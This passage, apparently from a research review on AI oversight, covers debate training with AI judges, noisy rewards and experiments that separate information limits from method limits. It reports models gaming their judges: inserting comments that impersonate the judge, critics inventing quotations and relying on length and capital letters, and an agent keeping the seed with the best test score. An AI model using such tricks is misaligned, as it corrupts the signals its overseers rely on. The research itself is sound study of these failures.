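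where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign. If it is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only makes this take longer. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues' team trained a small Qwen model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

A judge that is better than chance is not always good enough. The formula treats all wrong answers to a question as equally likely to win approval, but in the example above, J falls from 0.66 to −0.05 once every wrong solution is a bluff. Rad and colleagues note that a judge's error rates may drift in this way during training.

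*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found the predicted pattern in three families of models trained with software tests that let some wrong programs pass. It also warns that average error rates can hide problems with individual tasks. Before training, the models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs that the faulty tests later rewarded.

### Adding a critic to the training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early success, used a hidden-evidence task, where better debaters can help the judge simply by conveying more of the hidden text. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues asked whether debate would stop the student from exploiting the judge on competition-style math problems, where the judge sees the whole problem.

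The student was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The student started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

In the baseline, the student wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, a second copy of the student criticized the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favored the solution, its writer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles trained the same model. In a third setup, a program rewarded the student for matching the known answer. The baseline and debate used known answers only to measure progress.

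To track the quality of the verdicts, Kenton and colleagues calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge approves TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong.

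Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 63 of these and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61. If the student then learns to disguise its mistakes so well that the judge approves 27 of the wrong solutions, the MCC falls to 0. The approval rate rises from 72% to 90%, so the training reward also rises, even though the student is no more accurate.

The MCC is closely related to J. If c is the share of solutions that are correct and a is the share that the judge approves, then

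MCC = J × √(c(1 − c) / (a(1 − a)))

The two always have the same sign, so an MCC of zero also marks the point where the theory predicts that learning stops. However, the MCC can also fall when the student is not exploiting the judge. With the approval rates in the first half of the example, the MCC would drop from 0.61 to 0.39 if the student became 95% accurate, because few wrong solutions would be left to detect. This effect is small at the accuracies in this study, where a rise from 60% to 75% would lower the MCC by only about 0.02.

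### Two points higher, and no collapse

The table shows accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Stays level |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Stays level |

In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. At its peak, debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. (This figure takes the baseline's accuracy as zero, not the judge's own accuracy.)

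Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important. Without known answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that maintains its accuracy is more useful than one the developer has to stop at the right moment.

The two-point gain comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs, with only one run on known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also ran at a slower pace, which could explain its stability, since a baseline slowed to match might also have taken longer to decline. The higher peak is harder to explain this way.

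The baseline student used blatant tricks, inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The student assumed that the last letter had to be typed first, though it could also have been typed later or before lunch. It answered 128 instead of 704 and added made-up remarks such as "Easy win", and the judge approved the solution. Over the course of training, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

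Tricks like these may also be easier to learn than mathematics. Students trained on the judge's verdicts lost much less reward on new problems than the student trained on known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same whatever the question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Systematic error is so damaging in training because a student can discover it on a few problems and exploit it on all of them.

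With a critic present, the student still took shortcuts but stopped using the more blatant tricks. Some critiques worked the way debate is supposed to work. In one problem, the student's answer depended on a quantity reaching a certain minimum. The critic pointed out that, at that minimum, an equation that needed three real solutions would have only one. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

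### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge weaker by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared the baseline, debate with one critique, and debate where the proposer could also answer the critique.

The baseline student exploited this judge quickly. Debate with one critique did better, and debate with a rebuttal did best, both in accuracy and in preserving the judge's MCC. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with one critique.

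For a designer who has to use the weak judge, the shortfall with one critique was therefore largely a method limit, because the same judge supported better training once the protocol added another turn from the stronger model. Restoring the judge's reasoning under the original protocol also removed the shortfall, so attributing it to the judge would be equally accurate. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

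The weak judge's MCC with the rebuttal started lower than the normal judge's with one critique, but it declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level for keeping accuracy high. The theory of noisy rewards gives a reason, since a low but positive J only slows learning, while a falling J may eventually reverse it.

Why the rebuttal helped is less clear. The judge paid more attention to mathematical details when it had a rebuttal, which is encouraging. But the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the proposer answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Some of the benefit may have come from letting both sides use the same tactics.

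### A critic that knows the answer but cannot get it across

After debate training plateaued, the student still scored 2.6 points below the one trained on known answers. The critic may have been unable to recognize wrong solutions, or it may have recognized them without this affecting the verdict. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using correct labels.

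A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well on new problems. A second critic was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, whether by defending a correct solution or refuting a wrong one, and it improved only slowly. The model could therefore tell right solutions from wrong ones, and much of the difficulty was in turning the critic's judgment into a correct verdict from the judge.

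Kenton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that the judge may be too noisy for the critic to learn which arguments work. Suppose a better critique raises the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 65%. The critic's average reward rises by 5 points, but chance typically moves the average of eight votes by about 17 points. More votes or more training would eventually reveal the difference, so this noise would be a method limit.

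The other possibility is that nothing the critic could write would change the judge's first assessment. In that case, more votes would not help, and the judge and protocol together would have reached an information limit. This is not true of all AI judges, since the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings followed the critic closely.

A third possibility is that the critic discovers an answer is wrong by solving the problem itself, without finding the mistake in the solution. It would then do well at classification but have little to show the judge. Even finding the mistake may not be enough, because the judge has to rule on the final answer, and flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a correct one. Kenton and colleagues point out that the judge may then have to work out the answer for itself, which removes some of the advantage that debate should give it.

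The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the two critics' rewards are not directly comparable and the researchers did not study the critics' arguments in detail. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the same solutions with and without a correct critique would at least show how often the critique changes the verdict.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

All the main debate runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for exceeding the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. In their summary of the study, Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

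The critic did this even though its instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because only a verdict against the solution earned a reward. It behaved the same way when prompted instead to make the strongest case against the solution.

Even a stubborn judge can be easily swayed by length and emphasis while paying little attention to whether an argument is sound. Allowing longer arguments then makes its verdicts worse. The word limit makes the verdicts more informative about the truth, even though it reduces how much evidence a critic can present.

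This collapse, too, could be due to either the protocol or the judge. Limiting the critic's words was enough to keep training stable, but training might have been stable without a limit if the judge had ignored length. Nobody tested this. The 150-word limit may also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error, and such errors could account for some of the remaining 2.6 points.

Kenton and colleagues do not require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a defense attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts, and after training they keep only the student's ability to write a first solution. The contest does have to reward good solutions, and a critic that wins by using capital letters is a sign that the contest may stop rewarding them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless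 something in the training counteracts it.

### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one by Wells and colleagues, which had a less reassuring result. Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic on math problems, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Debate improved the proposer's accuracy more than training without a critic did. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn.

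Accuracy can rise in these conditions because the student learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge approves only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 90% of solutions are correct, its verdicts are right 36.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. But J is still 0.25, so correct solutions receive more reward on average than wrong ones and the student continues to improve.

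Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they instructed both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, while the critic kept inventing errors. The judge's MCC was lower than in ordinary debate, but the student's peak accuracy was about the same. A drop in the judge's performance therefore warns that the training signal may be worse, but it doesn't directly measure the harm to the student.

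Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the tasks. Wells and colleagues' student could already solve most of its problems, so they restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) to make room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' word limit is another likely cause. Wells and colleagues' critic could write several times as much, and Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of exploitation when they set no limit.

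The unlimited critic affected accuracy differently in the two studies. If a critic wins every debate, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward and J is zero. The critic in the preliminary Gemini runs came close to winning every debate, whereas the Llama judge may still have approved enough correct solutions to guide the student. That would explain why only the Gemini student's accuracy collapsed, but neither study tested this.

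### Does the critic need training?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. To imitate a better-trained proposer, the researchers picked the highest-scoring solution from a random group of up to 20. To imitate a better-trained critic, they picked the critique that lowered a solution's score the most.

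Without a critic, picking the judge's favorite solutions made the proposer less accurate on programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this and reduced exploitation of the judge on formal proofs. Picking the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. If this also holds for real training, a good prompt for the critic could replace much of the adversarial game.

Arcadia Alignment considers the evidence inconclusive because the main experiment had only 28 questions and could not detect small gains. Results also varied between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, better critiques helped because they included numerical counterexamples. One faulty program gave 6 as the expected length of a random walk. The winning critique wrongly gave the correct value as 4 instead of 5, so the judge reached the right verdict from a wrong calculation.

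A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped considerably, while selecting the harshest critique added little in most settings. This suggests that much of the judge's error was random noise. It also makes it more plausible that noise slowed the learning of Kenton and colleagues' critic, although the judges and tasks were different.

The Gemini study supports the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In preliminary runs, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential. The table compares the three set-ups.

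| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Math with much room to improve | Math the student had nearly mastered | Programming, visual puzzles, formal proofs |
| Debaters at the start | Slightly worse than the judge at solving problems | Stronger than the main judge | Stronger than the judge |
| Optimization | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Picking from up to 20 samples |
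| Critique length | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Judge | Reasons before its verdict | Smaller model in the main runs | Gives a one-word verdict |

The debaters' starting ability may matter most. Sonnet 4.6 could probably find flaws that the Qwen judge missed, so its ordinary critiques were already useful. The Gemini student started slightly weaker than its judge, and its critic may have needed training before its critiques were useful.

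The amount of optimization also differed. Picking from 20 samples can only find arguments that the model already produces fairly often, and it treats each question separately. Reinforcement learning can build up a rare trick over thousands of examples and apply it across questions. A fixed critic might therefore withstand picking from 20 samples but not reinforcement learning. The one-word verdict seems less important, because letting the judge reason about the programming problems improved accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little.

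Training can make a critic better at finding flaws and better at manipulating the judge. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) found that trained critics were more effective than fixed ones for factual writing and programming. The critic in *RLAC* has to name a specific flaw, such as a test that the program will fail, and earns a reward only if an external validator confirms it. Persuasive language earns no reward, so training can improve the search for flaws without rewarding manipulation. This requires a validator that can recognize a flaw once the critic has named it.

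## How to design an experiment that tells the limits apart

If any method reaches the target using only the overseer's signal and the student's own knowledge, that information was enough, which rules out an information limit. Repeated failure doesn't prove that the limit exists, however many methods are tried, because the next one might still succeed. In the example from Somerstep and colleagues, deconvolution succeeds after two standard methods fail.

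To prove an information limit, researchers need an argument that covers every possible method, such as one based on Fano's inequality. To apply it, they have to know how the truth, the overseer's signal and the student's knowledge are related, and nobody knows this for a real overseer and a pretrained student. Researchers can still rule out other explanations until an information limit is the most likely one left. They can also build artificial tasks where they know a limit exists.

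### Seven comparisons

Suppose an overseer is right on 70% of items, a student trained on its labels scores 71%, and a student trained on true labels scores 90%. PGR is then 0.05. Each comparison in the table tests a possible explanation for the missing 19 points, or for a similar shortfall in a debate.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Train on the same number of correct labels | Whether this student could learn the task from perfect supervision |
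| Train on random labels | How much the student gains from training alone |
| Train on correct labels with 30% flipped at random | Whether the harm comes from the pattern of the overseer's mistakes or just their number |
| Collect more labels from the same overseer | Whether the mistakes average out |
| Add a few clean labels | Whether a little outside information would make the signal usable |
| Show the same debates to a different judge | Whether the transcripts contained evidence that the first judge missed |
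| Search widely for better methods and score them on untouched data | A minimum for the attainable ceiling |

Everything else has to stay the same, including the items and the amount of training. The number of labels should change only if the comparison is meant to test its effect, and results from a small number of labels can be misleading. Oh and colleagues' student was nearly perfect on new items when trained on 20,000 of the overseer's labels, but when trained on only 75, it memorized them all and was about as accurate as the overseer.

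An experiment that adds clean labels also needs a control student trained on the clean labels alone, because a student can learn from them directly. Suppose adding 50 clean labels to the overseer's labels raises the student's accuracy from 71% to 86%, but a student trained on those 50 alone scores 66%. The overseer's labels must then have contained a lot of information that the student could use only with help. If the 50 clean labels alone produced 85%, the overseer's labels would have added almost nothing.

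The number of clean labels needed also depends on how many separate questions researchers use them to answer. Li and Cai simulated tests of whether training on each of 256 supervisors would help, allowing at most a 10% chance of any wrong answer. About 100 clean labels were enough when the same evidence answered the question for every supervisor, but 749 were needed when each supervisor required separate evidence.

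If a different judge does better with the same transcripts, the first judge missed something in them. The first judge could still face an information limit if it can't follow the argument. But if it improves with a new prompt or a majority vote over several readings, at least part of the shortfall was a method limit.

A failed search for better methods is stronger evidence of an information limit if the same search succeeds where a better method should exist. To test this, researchers could add mistakes to correct labels, in a pattern that the student's own knowledge should expose, and run the search on those labels first. If the search finds no better method there, its failure on the real labels is very weak evidence of an information limit.

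### What the overseer adds to what the student knows

Training a student shows only how much information one method extracted from the overseer's signal, so a readout test is a more direct measure of how much the signal contains. Researchers take a few thousand items with known answers and record the overseer's label and confidence for each, along with the untrained student's prediction and confidence. They use half of the items to fit a small model, the readout, that predicts the true label from all of these outputs. They then fit a second readout without the overseer's outputs and compare the two on the remaining items.

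In the example, suppose the readout is right 65% of the time without the overseer's outputs and 86% with them. This could happen if the overseer is confident on half the items and is right on 95% of those and 45% of the rest, while the student is right on 53% and 77%. The overseer's average is still 70%, and the student's is 65%. The readout learns to follow the overseer when it is confident and the student otherwise, so its accuracy is (95 + 77) / 2 = 86%. Plain training lost this advantage because it treated confident and doubtful labels alike. Most of the student's shortfall is therefore a method limit.

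The readout learned from true labels when to trust the overseer, and a training method might not have that help. This hardly matters here, because relying on confident labels is an obvious thing to try and a few dozen clean labels would confirm that it works. It would matter if the overseer got every item of some obscure type backwards. A readout with thousands of true labels would learn to reverse the overseer's labels on those items, but a method without clean labels might have no reason to. Refitting the readout with only 50 true labels would show how much it depends on having thousands.

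If the overseer's outputs raise the readout's accuracy only from 65% to 72%, an information limit is more likely but not certain. The readout uses one item at a time, so it cannot average out random errors across items. If all the overseer's mistakes were random, the readout could stay near 72% while a student trained on enough labels approached 90%. To account for this, researchers can also give the readout the predictions of a student trained on the overseer's labels for other items.

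The readout may also be too simple to use the information in the signal. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In the usual mathematical sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone who cannot decrypt them, they contain almost none. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all linear models. With T as the truth and L as the overseer's outputs,

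H_V(T | L) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(T | L) for any predictor f in V

I_V(L → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | L)

H_V is the uncertainty that remains with the best predictor in the family V, and I_V is the usable information. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. For narrower families, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, so the data processing inequality does not apply. Usable information is a good way to think about debate on visible-evidence tasks. When a critic points to a line of code, the program doesn't change, but the judge may now be able to use information it already contained.

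The readout test needs a conditional version, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conditional probing*. With K as the student's predictions, the usable information that the overseer adds is

I_V(L → T | K) = H_V(T | K) − H_V(T | K, L)

In the 86% example, this is about 0.4 bits per item. In the 72% example, it is about 0.08 bits, assuming the readout assigns the same confidence to every answer.

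Just comparing the overseer's accuracy with the student's could hide this contribution. An overseer who is right 60% of the time may seem useless to a student who is right 65% of the time, but may know exactly what the student doesn't. Hewitt and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured how much the second layer of the language model ELMo reveals about a word's part of speech. They got 0.16 bits when they subtracted what the word alone reveals from what the layer alone reveals. When they instead measured how much adding the layer improved a predictor that already had the word, they got 0.20 bits.

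Using a larger family of readouts never raises the lowest possible uncertainty, but it makes overfitting more likely. If accuracy levels off as researchers try larger readouts, with enough true labels to fit them, an information limit becomes more plausible. A fine-tuned language model could serve as a readout that even uses the overseer's written explanations, but it might learn to solve the task itself from the true labels. The comparison readout therefore needs the same model, questions and true labels, with only the overseer's outputs left blank.

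### From results to causes

The next table combines the readout with the main comparisons. In every row, the overseer is right 70% of the time and the original method scores 71%.

| Correct labels | 30% random errors | Best method found | Readout without / with overseer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 71% | 72% | Any result | Student limit |
| 90% | 88% | 88% | 65% / 86% | Method limit |
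| 90% | 88% | 72% | 65% / 86% | Method limit, or an ambiguity that a few clean labels would remove |
| 90% | 72% | 72% | 65% / 72% | Too few labels, or methods that cannot average out errors |
| 90% | 88% | 72% | 65% / 72% | Information limit, though not proved |

The third and last rows differ only in the readout. In both, the student copes well with random errors but not with the overseer's actual mistakes, and the search for a better method fails. Without the readout, a researcher could not tell whether to keep looking for a better method or to find a better overseer.

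The random-label control applies to every row, because a gain that random labels also produce is not evidence that the overseer contributed. Real results will often fall between the rows, because a shortfall can have several causes. If the best method reached 80% and the readout matched it, about half of the missing points would be due to a method limit and the cause of the rest would be uncertain.

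### Ideal observers and noise ceilings

When someone fails to see a faint target, the eye may have received too little information, or the brain may have used it poorly. Vision researchers distinguish these cases by calculating how well an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the available information, would do on the same task. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* explains that this separates the limits of what the eye records from inefficiency in the decisions that follow. Paying closer attention will hardly help a person who is right 74% of the time if the ideal observer is right 75% of the time, but it might help a lot if the ideal observer is right 95% of the time.

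The ideal observer's score corresponds to the attainable ceiling. Vision researchers can calculate it because they design the images and know how much noise they added. Oversight researchers have comparable knowledge only when the overseer is artificial, and even then they don't know everything a pretrained student has already learned. A readout is a practical substitute for the ideal observer, but its score can fall below the ceiling.

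Another technique is to skip a stage of the task. People often combine uncertain evidence with complicated expectations badly, either because they never learned the expectations properly or because they cannot do the calculation. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) gave people the probabilities so they did not have to learn them. A debate experiment could similarly give the judge the decisive passage or a confirmed flaw. If the judge still gets the answer wrong, they must have trouble with something other than finding the evidence.

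Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, developed a test that does not require an ideal observer. If the brain makes the best use of its information, neurons that reveal more about an image should also be more closely tied to the animal's choices. For a fixed image, the predicted correlation between a neuron's activity and the choice is

neuron's ability to distinguish the images / animal's ability to distinguish them

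If the neuron's ability is 0.5 and the animal's is 2, the correlation should be 0.25. Recordings from two monkeys were consistent with near-optimal use of the information in the visual cortex.

Researchers could apply the same idea to a debate judge by measuring how well each feature of a debate, such as a counterexample or the length of a speech, predicts the right answer and how strongly it affects the verdict. A judge who responds more to length than to correct counterexamples is failing to use information the debate provides.

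Yang and colleagues also explain how a poor method can have high efficiency. Some noise arrives with the signal, and averaging over more neurons doesn't remove it. They measure efficiency as the share of the total error variance that comes from this noise. If the signal noise has a variance of 4 and a poor decoder adds 1, the decoder's efficiency is 4/5, or 80%. If the signal noise has a variance of only 0.25, the same decoder's efficiency is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. The decoder adds the same error in both cases, and its efficiency is higher in the first only because the signal contains less information.

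Brain-imaging researchers estimate a different limit, the noise ceiling, by repeating the same measurement. As *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* explains, a model can predict only the part of the brain's response that recurs across repeats, so the size of that part is the best score a model could get. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* calculates a similar ceiling for categories from how often people disagree about the same face. If seven out of ten people call an expression fear, a model that gives one answer per face can match at most 70% of their labels for it.

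Having an overseer label the same items twice would be an easy way to test whether its mistakes are random. If it makes random mistakes on 30% of yes/no items, independently each time, its two labels for an item will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If they agree 97% of the time instead, most of the mistakes repeat. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers.

A noise ceiling, however, limits how well a student can predict the overseer, not how well it can learn the truth. An overseer who always misjudges functions for even-length lists is perfectly consistent, so its noise ceiling is 100% despite its errors. The test can also mislead in the other direction. A language model may give the same answer each time it sees an item and still make mistakes that follow no pattern across items, which a student could average out. Training on labels with random flips is the better check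 of whether a student can do this.

### Two rules, one set of labels

Researchers can also construct a case where they know the signal is insufficient by choosing two possible rules that would lead the overseer to give exactly the same signal. In the programming example, the rules could be "approve functions that work" and "approve functions that work on odd-length lists", with an overseer who tests only odd-length lists. The overseer labels the items once, and the researchers write a separate answer key for each rule.

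This turns the earlier argument about two worlds with the same labels into an experiment. If the two rules disagree on 25% of the items, any student will score at most 87.5% on at least one of the two answer keys. Pretraining may still make the student favor one rule, but the overseer's labels can't, because they are the same under both.

The most useful version runs the entire project twice, including the search for methods, once with each key treated as the truth. If the final students score 95% in both runs, information about the key must have leaked in, possibly through the instructions, the choice of items or the scores researchers used to select a method. With only one run, such a leak would look like a successful method.

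The final step is to add clean labels for some of the disputed items. If students then learn whichever rule the labels support, they could learn both, and they failed earlier because information was missing. If they still learn only one, the cause may be a student limit or a method that ignores the clean labels.

No published weak-to-strong or debate experiment appears to have run this test in full. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It used political statements with two answer keys, one for whether each statement is true and one for its political leaning. Methods that use no correct labels for the statements had to draw one of these answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and only the prompt indicated which. When prompted for political leaning, every method gave answers that matched that key better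 than the truth key. All but one type of method still matched the political key better when prompted for truth.

These failures do not demonstrate an information limit, because the prompt identified the right key. The models or methods failed to use that instruction. Without it, the experiment would have been a two-rules test. The poem experiment by Wen and colleagues had the opposite problem. Nothing in the prompt revealed the preference for poems about the sun, but there was only one answer key.

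Research on language learning offers another useful design. Children hear few sentences that distinguish rules based on word order from rules based on grammatical structure, yet they learn the structural ones. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) describes training models mostly on sentences that fit both kinds of rule, then testing them on sentences that fit only one. The researchers also varied the number of distinguishing sentences in training. An oversight experiment could vary the number of clean labels in the same way.

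These experiments suggest that one training run is not enough. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that when the training data mix simple and complex sentences, training becomes unstable and the rule a model learns is hard to predict. A student that follows the intended rule once may have done so by chance. If it follows that rule in every run, the preference must come from its pretraining or design, because the labels fit both rules equally well.

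Finding suitable rules takes care. In a simple example from *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023), every item is a 0 or a 1, and the signal shows only whether two items differ. Swapping all the zeros and ones leaves every signal unchanged, so a student can fit the signals perfectly and get every item wrong. But real overseers may give the same label under both rules with different confidence or a different explanation, and a method could use that difference. When Anahtarci tested two proposed readings of an instruction on new items, the readings did not consistently fit the answers that the AI judge considered possible.

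*LLM-IDEA* (2026) audits a benchmark in which AI agents run experiments to discover the laws of simulated worlds. For claims about mechanisms, the audit fits a rival explanation to the true world's behavior across 65 permitted experiments and checks whether any experiment could tell the two apart despite the noise. In two worlds, full marks required a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. Agents also did badly in a world with dark matter, and the scores alone would not have shown that the cause was different. Experiments in that world could reveal the answer, so the low scores were due to the agents' abilities.

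### When nobody knows the answers

The main objection to these tests is that most of them require correct answers, which real oversight lacks. A readout and the true-label ceiling both need them. If developers had enough true labels to run every comparison, they could often train on those labels and do without the overseer.

Results from tasks with known answers apply to other tasks only if the overseer fails for similar reasons. People given five minutes to read a story may make different mistakes, which a vote can correct. Reviewers of code that nobody fully understands may all overlook the same flaw. A method that works for the first group could fail for the second, even if both groups have the same error rate.

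Fitting a readout on easy questions and using it on hard ones would avoid part of the problem, but Canavan and colleagues' results show that this can be unreliable. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it to detect malicious computer commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. With the 8B model, the figure was only 67%, although another method could reach 75%. Without labels for the commands, they could not have known how well the classifier worked on either model.

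The methods' own confidence would not have been a reliable warning either. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the math. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a related limit for training with an unreliable checker. Even if developers know that a student is exploiting the checker, they may not be able to tell from its training records which accepted answers are wrong. They may still be able to reduce the exploitation, which doesn't always require identifying every case.

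Developers can still ask the overseer to label items twice, look for contradictions, and test whether more labels change the student's behavior. They can also look for pairs of rules that the overseer cannot distinguish, because they can write an answer key for each rule without knowing which one is right. Experts can then check a sample of the items where the keys disagree.

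## Why method rankings lose meaning when the signal is the limit

Suppose an overseer is right on 70% of items, the true-label ceiling is 90%, and the attainable ceiling is 72%. Every method that at least matches the overseer then has a true accuracy between 70% and 72%, which is a PGR between 0 and 0.10. Researchers can still rank these methods by score, but the ranking depends on differences that most experiments are too small to measure.

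### How many items a one-point difference takes

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives statistics for comparing language models. The standard error of an accuracy s measured on n items is √(s(1 − s) / n). At 71% accuracy and 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.4 points, or 0.07 PGR. A method with a true PGR of 0.05 could easily score anywhere from −0.09 to 0.19, a range almost three times as wide as the range of true scores.

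Suppose one method would truly score 71% and another 72%, and researchers test each on a separate set of 1,000 items. The worse method will score higher about 31% of the time, and the difference will be statistically significant only about 8% of the time. Methods with true scores of 75% and 85% would almost never rank in the wrong order on test sets of this size.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of items an experiment needs. With the usual 5% rate of false positives and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

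n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the two methods' scores on a single item. With separate test sets, V is the sum of the two methods' own variances, here about 0.41. Detecting a one-point difference then takes about 32,000 items per method.

Testing both methods on the same items helps because items that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. V is then roughly the share of items on which only one method is right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that pairing typically halves V, which would reduce the requirement to about 16,000 items. Two students that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labels may agree more often than those pairs did. If only one student is right on 10% of items, about 7,800 items are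 enough.

Reading-comprehension tests need more questions, because several often concern the same passage. A student that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so questions that share a passage provide less evidence than the same number about different passages. On one such test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error, which multiplies the required number of questions by nine.

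A model that writes out its reasoning can also give different answers to the same question. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With unpaired scores, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the scores by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points. Averaging many answers to each problem as well lowers it further, to between 2 and 4.

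Adding test items does not reduce the variation between training runs. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point difference between two methods takes about 16 runs of each, even with an unlimited test set. The students that Oh and colleagues trained on images of digits had a standard deviation of at least 1.2 points, which would raise this to at least 23 runs. A paired test of one student per method can show that one student is better than the other, but not that its method is better.

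### The best of many seeds

A random seed sets the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Reporting the best of several seeds inflates a method's score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 4 equally good candidates scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above their mean, and the best of 16 scores 1.77 above it (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*).

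If runs vary by one point, the best of 16 will be about 1.8 points above the method's average, or 0.09 PGR, which is nearly the whole range available in the example. A method with 16 tries would therefore usually beat an equally good one with a single try.

Giving every method 16 tries doesn't make the comparison fair either. If two methods have the same average score, but the standard deviation across runs is one point for the first and two for the second, the second method's best run will typically be about 1.8 points higher. It would then rank first despite being no better on average.

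Picking the best of many methods can also push the reported score above the attainable ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 72%, ten methods are all truly at 71%, and each has its own test set of 1,000 items. The top score will average about 73.2%. A reader who trusted that score would conclude that there was no information limit at 72%.

Hu and Tang measured this kind of inflation in an experiment where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. With 16 items for choosing between rewrites, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points higher. Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse.

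Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items not used in the selection removed the bias on average. But individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points, so a small held-out test set can prevent systematic overstatement but can't rank methods that differ by one point.

Wen and colleagues report an extreme case in which one of their AI agents tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

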